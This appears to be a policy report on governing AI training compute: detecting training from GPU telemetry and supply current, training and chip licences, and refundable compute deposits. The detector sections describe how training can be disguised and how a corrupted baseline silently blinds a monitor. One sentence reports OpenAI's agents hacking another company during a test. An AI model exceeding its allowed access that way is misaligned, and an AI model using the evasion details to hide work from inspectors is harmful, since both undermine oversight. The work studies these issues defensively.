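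The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. About half of the training recordings were of attempts to disguise the training. Software that learned from some of the recordings classified the rest as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy. It was also at least 99% accurate on each type of GPU that was missing from the recordings it learned from. But it detected only 43% to 87% of training under the hardest disguises, which were also missing from those recordings and which the researchers designed using knowledge of an earlier version of the software.

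The software wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment in a data centre using all 10,000 of its chips to serve customers. An inspector would have to combine readings from many chips over a long period before accusing anyone, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test how well that works at scale. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, whereas Meta used 16,384 for its Llama run.

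Trust in the readings is a bigger obstacle. A cloud provider can collect them from a customer's chips because it controls the underlying system. A company that owns its chips also controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds in that case only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them on their way to the inspector and confirms that the monitoring software is genuine. Engineers would still have to build that protection.

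### Detecting training from the supply current

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 200,000 times a second. The inspector would own the probe, and the chip's operator could not touch it.

Rahman and Tajdari's software takes the usual approach of learning what training looks like, so it needs examples of training. Kimpson's software doesn't need them because it learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. The declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The 23.4 hours of recordings also included ordinary training and five ways of disguising it, but the software did not learn from these.

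The detector examined the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a separate day of recordings, set to raise an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. These recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden within declared work, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

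That false-alarm figure is weak evidence because the chip generated replies for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarm while the chip was generating replies, but so short a test is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration. Harmless scientific computing sets off the monitor almost continuously, so inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

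This experiment resembles a data centre even less than the telemetry one does. Kimpson used one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. A real operator may serve dozens of models under changing demand, and inspectors would first have to record every kind of declared work. Kimpson also did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to the monitor.

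### What a bad baseline does

The method depends on the baseline, the recording of declared work that later measurements have to match. Kimpson found that a faulty baseline can fail in two ways:

- **With alarms.** When the baseline left out idle time altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. It was useless, but an inspector would notice at once.
- **Without alarms.** The software uses one set of recordings to learn the declared work and another to set its alarm threshold. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training in either set can have the same effect.

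A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be faulty. Kimpson advises inspectors to watch the baseline being recorded, to confirm that no training takes place, and to repeat the recording over several days, because a baseline from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run some training of their own and check that the monitor detects it. This test exposed the second fault, as the silent monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training while the working one flagged 100%. But a monitor with another corrupted baseline passed the same test and still missed disguised training, so the test has to include work that closely resembles what the operator declared.

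Inspectors could do without the baseline by using software that had learned elsewhere to recognise training, but Kimpson's results suggest that this is also risky. Two classifiers published by other researchers disagreed on the new recordings. One mistook all the declared prompt-reading for training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised runs.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers expect their provider not to look at their work. Providers' terms generally let them look only with permission, to keep the system running, or when the law requires it. Usage records can also be sensitive. A competitor that learned of a booking for 30,000 chips would know that a large training run was coming. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. Reporting across borders is harder because foreign customers may not want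 their records to reach the US government, and European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Erben and colleagues would keep satellite and energy monitoring as a last resort against high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

Heim and colleagues reply that coarse records can suffice. The number of chips and the hours of use are enough to calculate a compute budget, and neither includes any code, data or model. Providers already keep these records for billing. They could retain them and report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The rules could also exempt everyone who rents too little compute to train a leading model.

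Checking compute budgets works well for most customers, because a small enough budget proves that they did not train a very large model. It works much less well for the biggest developers. A company that serves a popular chatbot always has enough chips for a very large run, so its budget can never rule one out. To learn how such a company used its chips, an authority would need finer measurements or access to the work itself, and these companies have the most valuable secrets to protect.

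## How would a licence to train work?

Under a training licence, the authority decides whether a developer may train a model. Under every scheme described so far, the developer decides and the authority finds out, sometimes only by searching. Even New York's office has no express power to reject a complete disclosure statement.

### One run from application to appeal

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a country that requires a licence for every run above 10^26. The developer plans to use 65,000 H100 chips, which would take about 90 days at 40% utilisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches several of the steps below, and the rest follow the usual pattern of other licences.

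The application would contain mostly the same facts as a registration, such as the planned compute, chips, location and dates, but the developer would have to send it earlier. A developer can register a run days before training starts, because it does not need to wait for approval. A licence applicant would want approval before it paid for 65,000 chips. It would probably apply one to three months ahead, when it has a design but only a rough compute estimate.

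The developer would attach a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators already require safety cases from companies that build and operate nuclear power plants. Belfield's version would cover the abilities and risks the developer expects, the developer's security, and its plans for testing. Outside auditors could review it. A registration authority could ask for the same documents, but the developer could train while officials read them.

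The authority would then approve the run, approve it with conditions or refuse it. This decision is the main difference from registration. In Belfield's plan, a run should not go ahead if the developer cannot assure regulators that the risks are low enough. The law would also have to say what happens if the authority misses its deadline, because if silence counts as refusal, an understaffed office can block a run without giving a reason.

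Conditions might include a cap on compute, pauses for testing and a minimum level of security. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for AI models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Requiring the third level then would have halted every leading developer.

Inspectors would use the same replays, hardware signatures and usage records as under registration, but if they found a breach, they could have the licence withdrawn and the run stopped. A registration authority can only impose penalties unless another law lets it intervene.

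A developer that wanted to train beyond its cap would have to renew the licence. Renewal would help with models that a company updates indefinitely, since each new block of compute would need a fresh decision. A developer that lost its case could appeal to a court. Under registration, it might keep training while it appealed against a fine, but an applicant refused a licence could not train while it waited. A year in court could make a 90-day run commercially worthless even if the developer won.

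Belfield would introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and only later need approval, which rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already require. Regulators would make a second decision before release, based on independent tests. Governments would prevent developers that did not submit to oversight from accumulating enough advanced chips to train potentially risky frontier systems. The plan assumes that training compute will continue to drive progress. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

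### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that comes closest to a training licence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause the development of other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold.

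Press accounts differ on what would come after the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes plans that companies would submit before development and a final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need government authorisation to develop a covered model. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) likewise describes a permitting process. The first stage would be a training licence only if the department could refuse a plan. Otherwise it would be closer to registration, with approval required only before release.

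Wilkins reports that under the bill, the department's secretary could adjust the threshold over time and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. A company could lose its authorisation, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison or a 10-year ban from the industry.

The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described the bill as unlikely to pass under the Republican majority. The new majority may improve its chances, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could also veto the bill.

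Other proposals would let developers train without permission. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, would bar a company from deploying an advanced system unless it met the bill's requirements, which include providing details of the system's training and architecture. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The Energy Department would run a testing programme and give developers formal reports on the risks it found, according to CongressDocket's summary. As the bill is worded, a bad result would not in itself block a release.

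Three proposals would let a developer proceed until the government acts. The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, and companies could challenge its use in federal court, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Another bill, described in Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, would require the government to go to a judge to stop a model, and would allow this only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or harm to more than 50 people.

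### How a chip licence works

A legal licence does not physically stop anyone from training without one, but a chip licence could. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would work:

1. The authority issues a file that names one chip by its permanent device number, has a serial number of its own and states an amount of work. The authority signs the file with a secret key.
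2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can change. A forged file fails this check.
3. The chip also rejects a file made out to another device or one with an old serial number, so the owner cannot copy a licence or use it twice.
4. A meter counts the work. It could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor). One detailed design uses clock cycles because they are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for operations.
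5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new file.

In the hypothetical run, each of the 65,000 chips would need an allowance of about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. If the authority issued it in weekly portions, it would sign about 845,000 files over the 90 days. Small portions would let the authority halt a run within days, but a fault in the issuing system would halt honest runs just as quickly. Under one proposal, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance, so the 90-day run would take almost 25 years.

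Several of the parts are similar to technology already in commercial use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes hardware-enforced licensing as needing further research and development, and cites an assessment that no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms exist.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Secure Boot, which checks a computer's firmware at start-up; Intel On Demand, which sells licences for extra chip functions | A version for AI chips that can withstand an owner determined to break it |
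| Meter | Counters for operations, data traffic and power on the H100 | Protection from the owner, who can reach these counters through the firmware |
| Slowdown or stop | Secure Boot's refusal to start a computer with altered firmware | A limit that the owner cannot bypass |
| Device number and key storage | Secret keys built into the H100 at the factory | Storage and casing that resist laboratory tools and still let the chip cool |
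| Joint approval by several governments | Designs on paper | A prototype, and rules for a government that does not respond |

The meter may be the hardest part to adapt. Manufacturers included the existing counters to help engineers find faults, not to enforce limits on the chip's owner. The proposed alternative is to build thousands of small security blocks into the chip, each able to stop some essential circuitry when the allowance runs out. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single casing would protect them all.

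Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, according to an estimate that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that started in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without these mechanisms.

Even a perfect meter would not show what the computation was for, so a company could use part of its chatbot's allowance for an undeclared training run. A chip licence is more useful against smuggling, because a stolen or diverted chip becomes nearly worthless once its allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues also expect chip licences to work better than limits on cluster size if developers learn to train across many small sites, since each chip counts its own use.

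### Why ask before training?

Authorities often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Belfield considers that too late if the model can cause serious harm or be stolen. A check before release also misses models that developers keep for their own use, which is a gap in several existing laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. This supports the claim that harm can occur during testing, but a training licence would have helped only if its conditions had covered how OpenAI contained such tests.

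Licensing also requires the developer to produce the evidence. Under the bill Mehr describes, officials would have to show a judge that a disaster was imminent, even though the developer holds most of the relevant information. A licence applicant gains nothing by withholding a test result the authority needs, but it could still present that result selectively, so the authority would need experts able to notice what was missing.

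### Delay, and the nuclear example

The wait for a decision could cost more than the paperwork. If the developer rented its 65,000 chips for an assumed $2 an hour each and left them idle, every day of waiting would cost about $3.1 million. A 60-day review would cost two-thirds as much as the run. Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work because large developers already do one before a big run, but this doesn't address the cost of waiting.

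Belfield borrows the safety case from nuclear licensing, where a cautious regulator can take years to decide. In March 2008, Southern Nuclear applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for licences to build and operate two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission granted them in February 2012, its first approval to build a new reactor since 1978. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would become 200 to 500 times bigger during a review that long.

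Nuclear licensing is also expensive for newcomers. NuScale, a company with a new design for a small reactor, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application to have the design certified. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in early 2023.

These cases are a warning about what a licensing system can become, but a poor guide to how licensing would work for AI. A nuclear regulator approves a plant that may stand near a town for decades, whereas a training licence would cover a few months of computing. Vogtle's longest delay also came after licensing, when the first new reactor took another eleven years to enter commercial service.

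Prior review can be faster, as it is for American drug trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. An AI authority could use the same rule and let a developer apply before its chips arrived. The developer would know the longest it would have to wait for a first answer, although the authority might order a hold whenever it could not finish its review in time.

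### Judging a model that does not exist

No official can test a model before it is trained, and compute alone is weak evidence of danger. This problem is especially clear in the Sanders–Casar bill, which, according to Roll Call, would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. A developer cannot show before training that its model will lack these characteristics.

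The best reply is to judge the developer's precautions instead of predicting the model's abilities. An authority can check whether the security works, whether the developer has planned suitable tests and who can stop the run. It can also license the run in stages. The hypothetical developer might receive permission for the first 2 × 10^25 FLOP, test the partly trained model and then ask to continue. Each stage would give the authority better evidence, though each pause would leave expensive chips idle. A model can also gain new abilities after passing a stage, so the authority would have to choose the intervals carefully.

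### Protection for established companies

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over many products, while a newcomer has to pay it before selling anything. A newcomer also suffers more from delay, because its investors may not wait. Established companies could lobby for demanding licence conditions that they already meet.

Belfield replies that a compute threshold would affect only a few companies, each once or twice a year. Whether that is true depends on the threshold. At the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the H100 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million to rent, which many start-ups can afford. A run of 10^26 would cost ten times as much. A licensing requirement at the Sanders–Casar threshold would therefore apply well beyond the largest companies, and newer chips would lower the cost further. The secretary could raise the threshold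 to compensate, but would first have to decide that the newly exempt models were safe enough.

### Abuse of the power to refuse

A government that can refuse a licence can favour its friends, punish a company that criticises it or demand concessions unrelated to safety. Chip licences would make such abuse more damaging, because an official could shut down existing computers without going to court. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a central authority with this power would also attract hackers. They cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. It was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy fears.

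Legislators could limit the danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and providing a fast appeal. A bill that lets one secretary define which AI is "advanced" leaves the courts with fewer standards to hold that official to. A chip licensing scheme could require several governments to agree before anyone withholds a licence file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such shared control of training runs as speculative. If issuing a licence required unanimous consent, each participating government could veto everyone else's training.

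### Training that moves abroad

A developer that expects to be refused a licence may train in another country. Cloud customers can switch to a provider in a less regulated place, and a company with its own data centres can build the next one overseas. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

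Belfield would keep developers from leaving by letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This could work while a few companies make nearly all such chips, but it needs a treaty that nobody has signed and would not affect chips already abroad. A country that licensed training on its own would have to rely on other attractions to keep developers, such as customers, skilled staff and electricity.

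### The two ways to be wrong

A licensing authority can refuse a safe run or approve a dangerous one. Suppose *p* is the probability that a run is dangerous, *H* the harm if the authority approves a dangerous run, and *B* the benefit lost if it refuses a safe one. Refusal does less expected damage when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If a safe model would be worth $1 billion and a dangerous one would do $100 billion of harm, the authority should refuse any run with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the harm would be $10 billion, the cutoff rises to about 9%. Nobody can currently estimate the danger of an untrained model precisely enough to tell 1% from 9%, so the decision would depend largely on whether the authority or the applicant had the burden of proof.

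The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will train the same dangerous model abroad, a refusal prevents only half the expected harm, and the 1% cutoff becomes about 2%.

A wrong refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrong approval, because the developer can improve its precautions and apply again, whereas nobody can recall a stolen model. But wrong refusals are harder to recognise, because a refused run leaves no model to test. If the authority approves a dangerous run, the result may be a disaster and a public inquiry, so officials who fear blame have a reason to refuse too often, and they could not detect this mistake from their own records.

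## How would a refundable charge or credit work?

Under a refundable charge, a developer can train whatever model it likes, but it pays a deposit on the compute and gets the money back only if it shows how it used that compute. Officials therefore don't have to judge a model before it exists. No refundable compute charge seems to be in force anywhere, so the rate and procedure below are invented. The theory comes from waste policy, where governments have used deposits for decades.

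### A $3.8 million deposit, step by step

Suppose a government charges $1 for every 10^19 FLOP, and a developer wants to repeat Meta's main training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

1. The deposit is 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 10^19, or $3.8 million. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $53 million, so the deposit adds about 7%.
2. The cloud provider adds the deposit to the developer's bill, at about 14 cents per chip-hour, and passes it to the tax office.
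3. After training, the developer signs a statement that gives the run's compute, dates and chips, identifies the resulting model, and confirms that the developer ran any safety tests the law requires.
4. An authority or approved auditor compares the statement with the provider's record of chip-hours and replays a sample of the training steps.
5. If the statement is correct, the tax office returns the $3.8 million. A developer that can account for only 3 × 10^25 FLOP gets $3 million back and forfeits the rest.

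The deposit would have to cover all work on large AI chips, including inference. Otherwise a developer could avoid it by describing a training run as work for customers. Including inference makes the scheme much bigger. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users' prompts. At the invented rate, OpenAI would pay a deposit of $100 million a year on that work and would also have to attest to it.

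Cloud providers are one possible collector of the charge. They know how many hours a customer used, but they may not know how close to peak speed the chips ran. A provider could therefore charge as if the chips always ran at peak speed, which would raise the deposit on this run to about $9.5 million. The developer would recover $5.7 million by proving that its chips averaged 40% of their peak, and the rest by proving what they computed. *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) calls this kind of charge a *presumptive tax*, because the taxpayer is presumed to owe the full amount until they prove otherwise.

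*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that cloud providers collect and audit a different tax, on the tokens that models produce for customers. If the provider and the AI developer are the same company, that company would have the same duties, so it would be auditing itself.

A deposit at the point of sale would also cover developers that own their data centres, but the chip seller would have to charge for computation the chip had not yet done. An H100 running for four years at 40% utilisation performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the deposit would be about $5,000 on a chip that Bornstein and Bedi value at $30,000. A company buying 16,384 chips, as many as Meta used, would pay about $82 million in advance and recover it over four years. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the scheme began would carry no deposit.

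The tax office could instead let companies calculate the charge on their own returns. That would be the simplest arrangement, but a company that hides a training run would also leave it off its return.

### Why charge everyone and then pay them back?

In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on pollution equal to the harm it does, and this has been economists' standard answer since. Somebody has to measure the pollution before the government can tax it. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, point out that a company can escape a tax on hazardous waste by dumping the waste at midnight. They show that a government can get the same result as that tax by taxing the product and subsidising clean disposal, both of which leave records.

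The simplest version for compute needs only four quantities. Let *Q* be all the compute a company buys, *C* the part whose use it can prove, *D* the remainder, and *T* the charge per unit. After the refund, the company has paid:

T × Q − T × C = T × D

The government taxes the unproven compute without finding out what it was for. It gets *Q* from bills and *C* from attestations, and does not need to observe *D*.

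In Fullerton and Wolverton's general model, the deposit and refund can have different rates. The deposit on a unit of product equals the harm from a unit of dumping times the extra dumping that comes with one more unit of product. The refund on a unit of clean disposal equals the same harm times the dumping it replaces. Different companies can pay the deposit and claim the refund, so a data centre's owner could pay the deposit and its customer could claim the refund.

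This theory assumes that the government knows how much harm a unit of dumping does. Nobody has such a figure for a unit of unproven compute. The theory is a good reason to combine a charge with a refund, but a legislature cannot use it to decide whether to charge $1 or $10 per 10^19 FLOP.

A plain tax on registered runs would be a mistake, since a developer could avoid it by not registering. Fullerton and Kinnaman, in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, studied a similar problem with fees for household rubbish collection. If people can only recycle their rubbish or put it out, the fee should cover the cost of collection and the environmental harm. If they can also burn or dump it, the best fee "changes sign", so the government should tax everything people buy and pay them to dispose of it properly.

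The drawback of a subsidy alone is that it makes the product cheaper, as Fullerton and Wolverton note, and people then buy more of it. A credit for attested training, with no charge to balance it, would make very large runs cheaper.

They also list practical problems, most of which have a counterpart in compute:

- Officials may struggle to identify every clean activity that deserves a refund.
- A high refund can lead people to steal waste and claim for it. A dishonest developer might claim twice for the same chip-hours.
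- If some pollutants are worse than others, the deposit has to match the worst, with partial refunds for the rest. A developer that proved its compute total but skipped a safety test might likewise get half its money back.
- The deposit has to apply to imports. For AI, the import would be access to a model that a company trained abroad without paying any deposit.

### Evidence from bottles and mines

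Refundable deposits already cover drinks containers, car batteries, motor oil, tyres and electronics. Walls (2011) reports in *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* that deposits perform better in economic models than recycling subsidies, advance disposal fees and several other policies. Walls calls for more real-world research, particularly on "upstream" systems, which pay the refund to a collector or processor instead of the consumer. A compute scheme that paid the refund to cloud providers would be an upstream system.

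The evidence from bottle deposits is encouraging. Michigan's return rate reached 95% after one year, according to a study that Bornstein and Bedi cite. In *Deposit-return systems & refillable containers*, Upstream, a group that campaigns for reuse, puts the average container recycling rate at 80% in American states with deposits and 28% elsewhere. Some of that gap may exist because states where recycling is popular are more likely to pass deposit laws. But Abreha and Robertson (2025), in *Importing Trash?*, also conclude from an extensive academic literature that deposits significantly increase recycling.

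A deposit scheme is much harder to run for compute than for bottles. A returned bottle is proof that nobody dumped it, and a machine can recognise one in seconds. An attestation about a training run is only a claim, and the developer can manipulate the figures behind the cheapest checks. If 95% of compute deposits were refunded, the cause could be excellent compliance or lax auditing.

Norwegian drinks producers join a bottle deposit scheme voluntarily in return for tax exemptions, according to Oxera's *Putting the genie back in the bottle* (2018). A compute scheme could exempt developers from the charge if they accept continuous monitoring, so that they don't have to tie up cash. In Malta, a private operator runs the bottle scheme and keeps unclaimed deposits, as *Seven lessons from the BCRS* describes. A cloud provider should not have that right, because it would profit whenever a customer's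 claim failed and would also hold the records used to decide the claim. It might also use the money to cut its prices. *On the Economics of Bottle Deposits* (2004) identifies this problem in the drinks market, where the proceeds from deposits tend to make drinks cheaper.

Mine reclamation bonds are a closer comparison, because each involves a large company and an inspector who must use judgement. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they mine. The regulator releases the bond in stages as the company restores the land, and can spend it on restoration if the company abandons the site.

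This works only if the money is available when it's needed and the bond is large enough. Some states accepted "self-bonds", which were little more than a company's promise to pay. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. Bonds for oil and gas wells can be too small. From 1960 until 2024, the minimum bond for a federal lease was $10,000, but plugging a single well can cost more than that. The operator then saves money by abandoning the well and losing the bond.

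The well bond shrank in real terms because it was a fixed sum. A charge per FLOP would grow relative to the cost of training, since computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price of the same amount of computing halved, the hypothetical deposit would rise from about 7% of the rental cost to 14%. The deposit could still be far too small compared with what a developer expects to earn from a hidden model.

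### A charge that rises as honest firms leave

A government could also vary the rate. *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) considers a government that knows an industry's total emissions but not each firm's. A firm can prove its own emissions and pay tax on those, or pay a default tax based on the average emissions of firms that have proved nothing.

Suppose four firms of equal size cause harm worth $0, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million, and a certificate costs $500,000. The default charge starts at the average, $4 million. The two least harmful firms get certificates because they would then pay only $500,000 and $2.5 million, including the cost of the certificate. The default rises to $7 million, the average of the other two. The third firm then gets a certificate too, because it would pay $4.5 million instead of $7 million. Only the most harmful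 firm is left without a certificate, so the default rises to $10 million.

Cicala and colleagues applied the model to methane from oil and gas fields in Texas and New Mexico. They estimated that a uniform tax on output would cut emissions by about 4% and a tax on each site's actual emissions would cut them by 80%. They expected nearly every site to certify under the voluntary scheme, which would bring the cut close to 80%. These results come from a simulation, but the European Union's border charge on carbon works in a similar way, applying high default values to foreign firms that do not certify their emissions.

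A government could estimate total AI compute from chip sales, but it would have no measured total of harm from which to calculate a default charge. It would have to choose a starting rate and raise it as more developers attested. Knowing which developers stayed out would still be useful. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* found patterns in Mexico's Clean Industry Program that fit a model in which certification helps inspectors decide where to look. An authority searching for undeclared training could start with companies that never claimed their deposits, although some would have decided that the refund was not worth the paperwork.

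### Deposits proposed for AI

Bornstein and Bedi suggest two refundable deposits for AI in a single paragraph of their January 2026 paper, which mainly proposes a market in tradable computing allowances. The first is an "environmental deposit" that a company would pay before training, in proportion to energy use. The company would get part of it back for training the model more efficiently or if the model ran efficiently afterwards. It would get the second deposit back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety issues.

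The proposal does not specify a rate, a compute threshold, the length of the period or who would check the claims. It also leaves "safety issues" undefined, even though a developer would lose its deposit by reporting one. A company that hid an incident would get its money back with interest, as would a careless company that happened to avoid one.

Neither deposit would reward a company for reporting its compute use honestly. A company could train a very efficient model in secret, and an unreleased model might cause no incident that outsiders noticed. A refund for attested compute would deal with those cases, but it would not show that the model was efficient or safe.

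### What existing and proposed tax credits reward

The most detailed proposal for an AI safety credit is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would give companies a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment and transparency. A company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with necessary redactions, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would administer the credit, which would expire after ten years.

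A company that raised its safety spending from $40 million to $60 million could receive $15 million if the credit covers everything it spent, or $5 million if it covers only the increase. The proposal does not specify which. The spending rule also penalises steady funding, since a company that stayed at $60 million the next year would no longer qualify.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, would rework existing research credits to reward safety research. Their plan, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, would also give credits to customers who buy safe AI and impose escalating tax penalties on companies that fail to comply. The penalties would fund public safety research. The plan is closer to a deposit-refund scheme than a credit alone would be, because companies lose money if they don't comply.

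Ordinary research credits already pay for some computing. US law counts the cost of renting computers for qualifying research towards its research credit, and Britain's research relief has covered cloud computing since April 2023. A developer claiming either one has to document what it spent and why, but doesn't have to account for the rest of its chips.

| Scheme | Status | What earns the money | Refundable? | Rewards attested compute use? |
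|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi, two deposits | Sketch | An efficient model, or a period without safety issues | Yes, in part or in full | No |
| ARI credit | Proposal | Safety research above the previous year's spending | Not stated | No |
| Eyal and Arbel | Academic proposal | Safety research; buying safe AI | Not stated | No |
| US research credit | Law | Qualifying research, including rented computers | No, though some small new firms can use it against payroll tax | No |
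| UK research credit | Law | Qualifying research, including cloud computing | Yes, within limits | No |

A government could still create something close to a deposit by combining a tax with a credit. Fullerton and Wolverton note that the two parts don't have to look like one scheme. If Congress taxed data centres and gave a credit for attested compute, companies that proved their use would get back some or all of the tax.

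### Protection from lawsuits

A state can also offer legal protection as a reward for compliance. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 proposal by Ball under which developers could opt into safety certification by private bodies that the government would oversee. In exchange, people harmed by someone's misuse of a certified product could not sue its developer.

This protection could be worth more than a deposit. If a developer estimates a 2% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit and certification halves that chance, the protection is worth $10 million to the developer, more than twice the hypothetical deposit. The treasury pays nothing, but some people with valid claims lose their compensation.

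California considered such a trade but dropped it. As first proposed, SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer may use the audit as evidence that it took care but could still lose.

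Under SB 813, auditors may accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A compute scheme would need the same rule, because an auditor paid a share of the refund would have a reason to approve every claim. However, SB 813's auditors will assess a system's risks, and the law does not require them to reconcile a developer's chip-hours.

### The 2026 dispute over taxing compute

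American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers three that would tax AI activity directly and describes none of them as refundable. Senator Ron Wyden suggested a tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used in data centres above one megawatt. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, proposed a tax on tokens with a rate that depends on unemployment. Salinas's tax on the electricity used by the chips themselves in the Llama run would be only about $190,000.

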